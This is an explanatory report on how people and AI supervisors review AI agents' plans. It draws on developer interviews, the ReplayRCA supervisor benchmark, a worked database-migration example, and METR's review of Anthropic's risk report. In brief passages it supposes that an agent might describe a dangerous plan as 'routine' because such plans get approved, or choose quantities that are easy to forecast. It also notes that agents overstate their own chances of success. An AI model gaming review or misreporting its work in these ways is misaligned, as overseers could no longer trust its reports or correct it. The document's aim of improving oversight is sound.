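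Correlated errors also make a second forecast less effective as a remedy for selection. In the 100-plan example, the winning plan was forecast to cause 14.5 units of harm on average but caused 32.3. An independent second forecast would average 32.3. With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, a second forecast would average 25.2 if it came from a different model family and 19.9 if it came from another copy of the same model. A reviewer who relied on the second copy would therefore underestimate the harm by about 12 units. The exact figures are only illustrative because the correlations come from quiz questions.

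## How could AI plans be reviewed in the light of this record?

Reviewers could ask an AI system for numbers, the results of similar past plans, a second forecast and a list of the effects left out, all of which impact statements usually lacked. They could also stop the work when it departs from the forecast, and score the forecast afterwards. Tests on AI systems give some support for a few of these measures, but the rest are inferences from the audits. The measures would also depend on the reviewers, and people take shortcuts, while AI supervisors often fail to fix the mistakes they interrupt.

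### How people review agents now

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for work at least once a week, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. They described four forms of oversight:

| Form | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Listing files that the agent must never delete |
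| Co-planning | Before the agent acts | Drafting a plan together, or splitting a large task into small ones |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Reading its log of actions |
| Post hoc review | After it finishes | Reading the changed code and running tests |

The developers rarely watched an agent at work. They put effort into the plan and then checked the result, often taking shortcuts. Several assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done, so they took a good plan as evidence of good work. Some also thought passing tests guaranteed that the code was correct.

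The first shortcut is risky if agents depart from their plans as often as developers of physical projects do. It also relies heavily on the developer's reading of the plan, which may be quick.

Checking the result was also hard, because the developers had not written the code and there was a lot of it. When they found a mistake and asked the agent to fix it, they felt they had to reread all of the code in case the fix had changed something else.

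The 17 developers were heavy users of agents, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews show how the developers said they worked, but not how many errors they missed.

### How well do AI supervisors catch mistakes?

An AI supervisor can read every step an agent takes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five AI supervisors in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one kind of task, an agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries. It had to find the current policy, subtract earlier refunds and notice that a memo with a dull title had changed the promised delivery dates during a strike.

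The supervisor followed a recording of the agent's work. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and wasn't told whether the run would end in failure. Each run had 17 of these checkpoints on average. Of the 87 runs, 62 would have failed without intervention and 25 would have succeeded.

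To measure whether an intervention helped, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention, replaced the agent's action and let the same agent finish the task five times. They then did the same with the original action, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Rise in success rate on failing runs (percentage points) | Intervened in successful runs |
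|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. They often stepped in at the wrong moment or made a change that did not solve the problem.

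GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When it saw a whole run and knew the run had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised live, the gain was 30.6 points. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no clear difference between live and after-the-fact results. A company should therefore test a supervisor on live work, even if it is good at diagnosing old failures.

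The agents in this test were small models making honest mistakes. The supervisors judged single actions, so the results don't show how well they would judge a forecast of a whole plan's effects.

### An agent asks to migrate a customer database

Suppose a retailer keeps two million customer records in an old database and wants an agent to move them to a new one. The agent proposes to copy the records, connect the shop's website to the new database and delete the old one. It submits this forecast (the company and all its figures are invented):

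> The migration will preserve all customer data with minimal disruption. I will back up the database first and monitor it for errors.

This forecast has most of the faults found in impact statements. "Preserve all customer data" restates the goal, and "minimal disruption" could describe an outage of two minutes or two hours. The agent offers the backup and the monitoring as mitigation but gives no evidence that anyone could restore the backup or that the monitoring would detect a lost record. The forecast also leaves out everyone who uses the database for something other than the shop.

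#### Testable quantities

The reviewer sends the forecast back and asks for quantities, dates and probabilities. The agent replies with three forecasts:

| Forecast | Agent's probability | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in the new database matches the old one at the switch | 98% | A separate comparison program |
| The shop cannot take orders for 15 minutes at most | 90% | The shop's order log |
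| Next month's invoices all go to the right customers | 95% | The accounts team |

Only one of the 1,105 human forecasts in Culhane's audit gave a numerical probability, whereas agents will usually give one when asked. But the programming agents that estimated their own chances of success were badly overconfident, so the reviewer shouldn't assume the 90% estimate is accurate.

#### A reference class

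The reviewer looks up 40 earlier migrations at the company whose plans also forecast an outage of 15 minutes or less. In 26 of them, or 65%, the outage stayed within that limit. That rate is a better starting point than the agent's 90%, unless the agent can show why this migration is safer, for example with a timed rehearsal.

Only five of the 40 involved customer records, and two of those kept the promise. This class is a closer match, but one more success would raise its rate from 40% to 60%. The reviewer could reasonably start at 65% and go a little lower.

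Evidence for this step comes from transport budgets and, less directly, from the programming agents, whose actual success rates would have been better forecasts than their own estimates. A reviewer would have to rely on rates from earlier cases.

#### A separate forecaster

Next, the reviewer gives the plan to a model from another developer but withholds the first agent's probabilities. The second model is not rewarded if the company approves the plan. It assigns probabilities of 97% for the records, 60% for the outage and 80% for the invoices, because it found that the accounting software reads the old database directly.

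The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for separating the checker from the party that wants approval, though it involved pollution readings, not forecasts. A fresh forecast from a second model also corrects part of the selection effect if the agent chose its plan from many drafts. But the two models may share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The human reviewer should also write down an estimate before seeing either model's. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

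#### Effects considered and excluded

The agent then lists the effects it considered on orders, logins, invoices and search speed. It also lists two things it excluded: the marketing team's weekly export, because it could not see that team's schedule, and the copies held by an outside delivery firm, because they were not part of the task.

The reviewer can act on these reasons. For example, a phone call to the marketing team would settle the first exclusion. Without the list, the reviewer would not know that the agent had failed to check.

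An agent can't list an effect it never thought of, so the reviewer asks staff in customer services and the legal team to write their own list before they see the agent's. They name eight effects, and six are on the agent's list. One of the other two is serious. Some customers will ask the company to erase their data during the copying, and their records could reappear in the new database.

This step is meant to address omissions like the one at the Romeriksporten railway tunnel. We can only infer whether such lists would catch many omissions by AI agents.

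#### A limit that stops the work

The company sets three limits in software that the agent cannot change:

- If any record does not match, the website stays on the old database.
- If the outage reaches 30 minutes, the website goes back to the old database.
- If the agent tries a step that is not in the approved plan, it has to ask again.

The second limit is longer than the forecast 15 minutes because rolling back also takes time and can go wrong. A limit of exactly 15 minutes would cancel many migrations that were about to succeed.

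The limits work only while the company can return to the old database. Once customers have placed orders that exist only in the new one, going back would lose those orders. The company therefore takes the deletion of the old database out of the plan and requires separate approval for it a month later. It also restores the backup on a spare machine before the migration starts.

The audits give two reasons for this. Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25 American mines, often long after approval, and many developers built something different from what officials had assessed. In a related test, *ReplayRCA*, supervisors could interrupt an agent before an irreversible action. Fixed numerical limits are simpler and more predictable, but they cover only what someone decided to measure.

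#### Scoring afterwards

On the night, every record matches and the outage lasts 22 minutes. A month later, the accounts team finds that all the invoices went to the right customers.

| Forecast | Outcome | Agent's squared error | Second model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records match | Yes | (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 | (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 |
| Outage of 15 minutes at most | No | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
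| Invoices correct | Yes | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.27** | **0.13** |

The second model scored better, but three forecasts about one migration are very little evidence. The main benefit is that the company now has 41 migrations in its reference class instead of 40. It should also ask the marketing and customer services teams what went wrong, without showing them the forecast first, because the score covers only the effects that the agent forecast.

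Follow-up in environmental assessment often failed because the data were missing, as they were for most of the forecasts at Hibernia. For the database, software can collect most of the measurements automatically if someone sets this up before the migration.

The support for the six elements is uneven:

| Element | Audit finding behind it | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testable quantities | Vague forecasts were hard to prove wrong | Tested: agents gave probabilities, but they were too high |
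| Reference class | Average UK overruns fell after uplifts, partly because budgets grew | Partly tested: actual success rates beat agents' own estimates |
| Separate forecaster | Auditors made fewer false reports under Gujarat's new rules | Inference, though tests show that models share errors |
| List of effects | Assessors rarely looked for effects outside the chosen scope | Inference |
| Limit that stops the work | Mitigation failed and projects changed after approval | Partly tested: AI supervisors prevented some failures |
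| Scoring afterwards | Few assessors learned how their forecasts had turned out | Tested in training: scoring improved one small model's calibration |

None of these tests covered the whole procedure. The elements might work less well together, for example if an agent learned to choose quantities it could easily forecast.

### What can 300 successful plans prove?

After a year, the retailer might want to let its agents act without review because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the agents have carried out 300 comparable plans, and someone has checked every result and found no serious miss, meaning a serious harm that the forecast left out or badly understated.

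If each plan has the same chance *p* of a serious miss, independently of the others, the chance of 300 plans without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true rate were any higher than that, a clean record this long would be quite a surprise. For large numbers, dividing three by the number of plans gives almost the same answer:

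| Plans checked, with no serious miss | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This is useful evidence about common failures, and it rules out with reasonable confidence that one plan in 20 goes badly wrong. But it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one plan in 1,000 went badly wrong, there would still be a 74% chance of 300 clean results, and at one in 10,000 the chance would be 97%. A record of 300 plans can therefore hardly distinguish the two rates, although a company whose agents carry out 10,000 plans a year would expect ten serious misses at the first rate and one at the second.

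A programmer who approves a dozen plans a day could reach 300 in five weeks, but would need about ten years to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the plans were comparable and that the checks would detect any serious miss. If 280 of the plans were small changes to product pages and only 20 were migrations, the limit for migrations is 14%. If the checks detect only half of serious misses, the overall limit doubles to about 2%. A new version of the model may also make different mistakes, in which case the old record is only a rough guide.

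The plans may not be independent either. If none of the 300 ran on a leap day, their record would not show whether a date error breaks every plan on 29 February. A track record therefore justifies reviewing routine plans less closely, but it is a poor reason to stop reviewing a new kind of plan or one that could do irreversible damage.

### When outside reviewers disputed an AI company's assessment

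When reviewers can't settle a question from a track record, they have to judge the evidence directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this in 2026 for a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

The question was how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

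According to the public version of the August report, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This claim was less certain in a private version that METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

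In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the more recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier rate. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

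With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible. The main problem was that the public sentence left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. The Norwegian forecasts lost the same kind of information when assessors condensed technical reports for officials. The company would have told readers more by giving the probability that it had crossed the threshold than by saying that it had not.

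According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week as METR's review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing suggests that readers should have treated the threshold as very close, though it doesn't prove that the August wording was wrong.

METR could dispute the wording because it had access to more than the public document. From August to October, Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, training data and interviews with staff. METR's earlier reviews used less evidence. Anthropic's February report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed that review,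 but it was published without redactions.

The deeper access came with redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to see the full version.

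The review also came almost three months after the report, when staff had long been using the models. It corrected the public record without delaying any decision. For the database migration, a reviewer would need the same kind of access before the website switches over, such as to the comparison program's output and the rehearsal logs.

### Would this make review too slow?

The full procedure would be excessive for correcting a spelling mistake. Suppose the retailer's agents submit 1,000 plans a week and a full review takes two hours. Reviewing all of them would take 2,000 hours a week, the work of about 50 full-time employees. If only 20 plans involve an irreversible step, reviewing just those would take 40 hours, the work of one employee.

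Developers already make this kind of distinction. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who read and approved every line of code for important systems, and others who let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

The danger is in how the company sorts the plans. BP's well in the Gulf avoided a detailed assessment because regulators had exempted the class of actions it belonged to. An agent could similarly describe a dangerous plan as routine, by mistake or because it had learned that plans described as routine get approved. Sorting plans by what the agent's permissions allow it to do would be safer, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however it describes its plan. The company could also fully review a random sample of the routine plans to check whether the sorting works.

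Some systems act too fast for any human review. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car engine's fuel injection pump, where engineers have to build in the limits beforehand. They also warn that a person in the approval process may only tick a box if the system was never built to respect that person's judgement. In that case, removing the person might lose very little, but the company could no longer claim that someone had checked.

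### What happens when reviewers tire?

People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They connect it to an older problem in automation, where operators get less practice the better a system works, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. If developers also train models on these approvals, the models could learn from careless ones that bad plans are acceptable.

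Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important points, rotating reviewers, training people to notice fatigue and keeping up their skills. They argue from earlier research and ran no experiment. They also rely partly on the interviews with developers, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent evidence.

A company could measure the problem by occasionally adding a plan with a known fault. If a reviewer catches 19 of 20 such plans in the morning and 12 of 20 in the late afternoon, the company should probably move its migrations to the morning.

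AI supervisors do not get tired, but they can exhaust the people who receive their warnings. In *ReplayRCA*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash intervened in all 62 failing runs and three of the 25 successful ones, so 95% of its interventions were justified. But 71% of the runs in that test were heading for failure. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 tasks, of which 5% would fail, and the supervisor intervenes at the same rates:

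- Failing tasks: 50 × 100% = 50 warnings
- Successful tasks: 950 × 12% = 114 warnings

Fewer than a third of the warnings would now be justified. In the simulation, unnecessary interventions did almost no harm, because the supervisor changed one action and the agent still finished its task. A person who has to investigate every warning may soon start to ignore them. The 12% is a rough figure from only 25 runs, so the company would have to measure the rate on its own tasks.

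### What if there is no plan to approve?

An agent that works continuously may never submit a plan. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head had to approve every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only read a monthly summary, she could find out too late that the agent had revealed unpublished results to a journalist.

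Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent approve the conditions under which it works. Before it starts, she sets rules, limits and the situations in which it must hand a message over to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. They acknowledge that this could create an illusion of control, since she may write the wrong rule, the agent may misread or break it, or she may overlook the problem in the logs.

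Setting limits in advance is easier for well-understood machines. Manheim and Homewood mention automatic flight systems, which have specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and medical pumps, which have fixed dose ranges. Email has no equivalent of a safe altitude, so the secretary agent's rules will have more gaps.

An agent that works continuously can still forecast the results of a period of work. Suppose that after the migration, the retailer's agent spends its time merging duplicate customer records. The company could approve one week at a time, based on a forecast that the agent will make about 5,000 merges and that no more than 1% will combine two different people. At the end of the week, staff could check a random sample of 300 merges. Finding no mistakes would support the forecast, by the same calculation as for the 300 plans.

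The company would also have to limit the damage before the sample is ready. The agent could keep the original records so that staff can undo any merge, and refer cases to staff when the two addresses differ. Otherwise, one customer's parcels might go to another from Monday until staff find the mistake on Friday.
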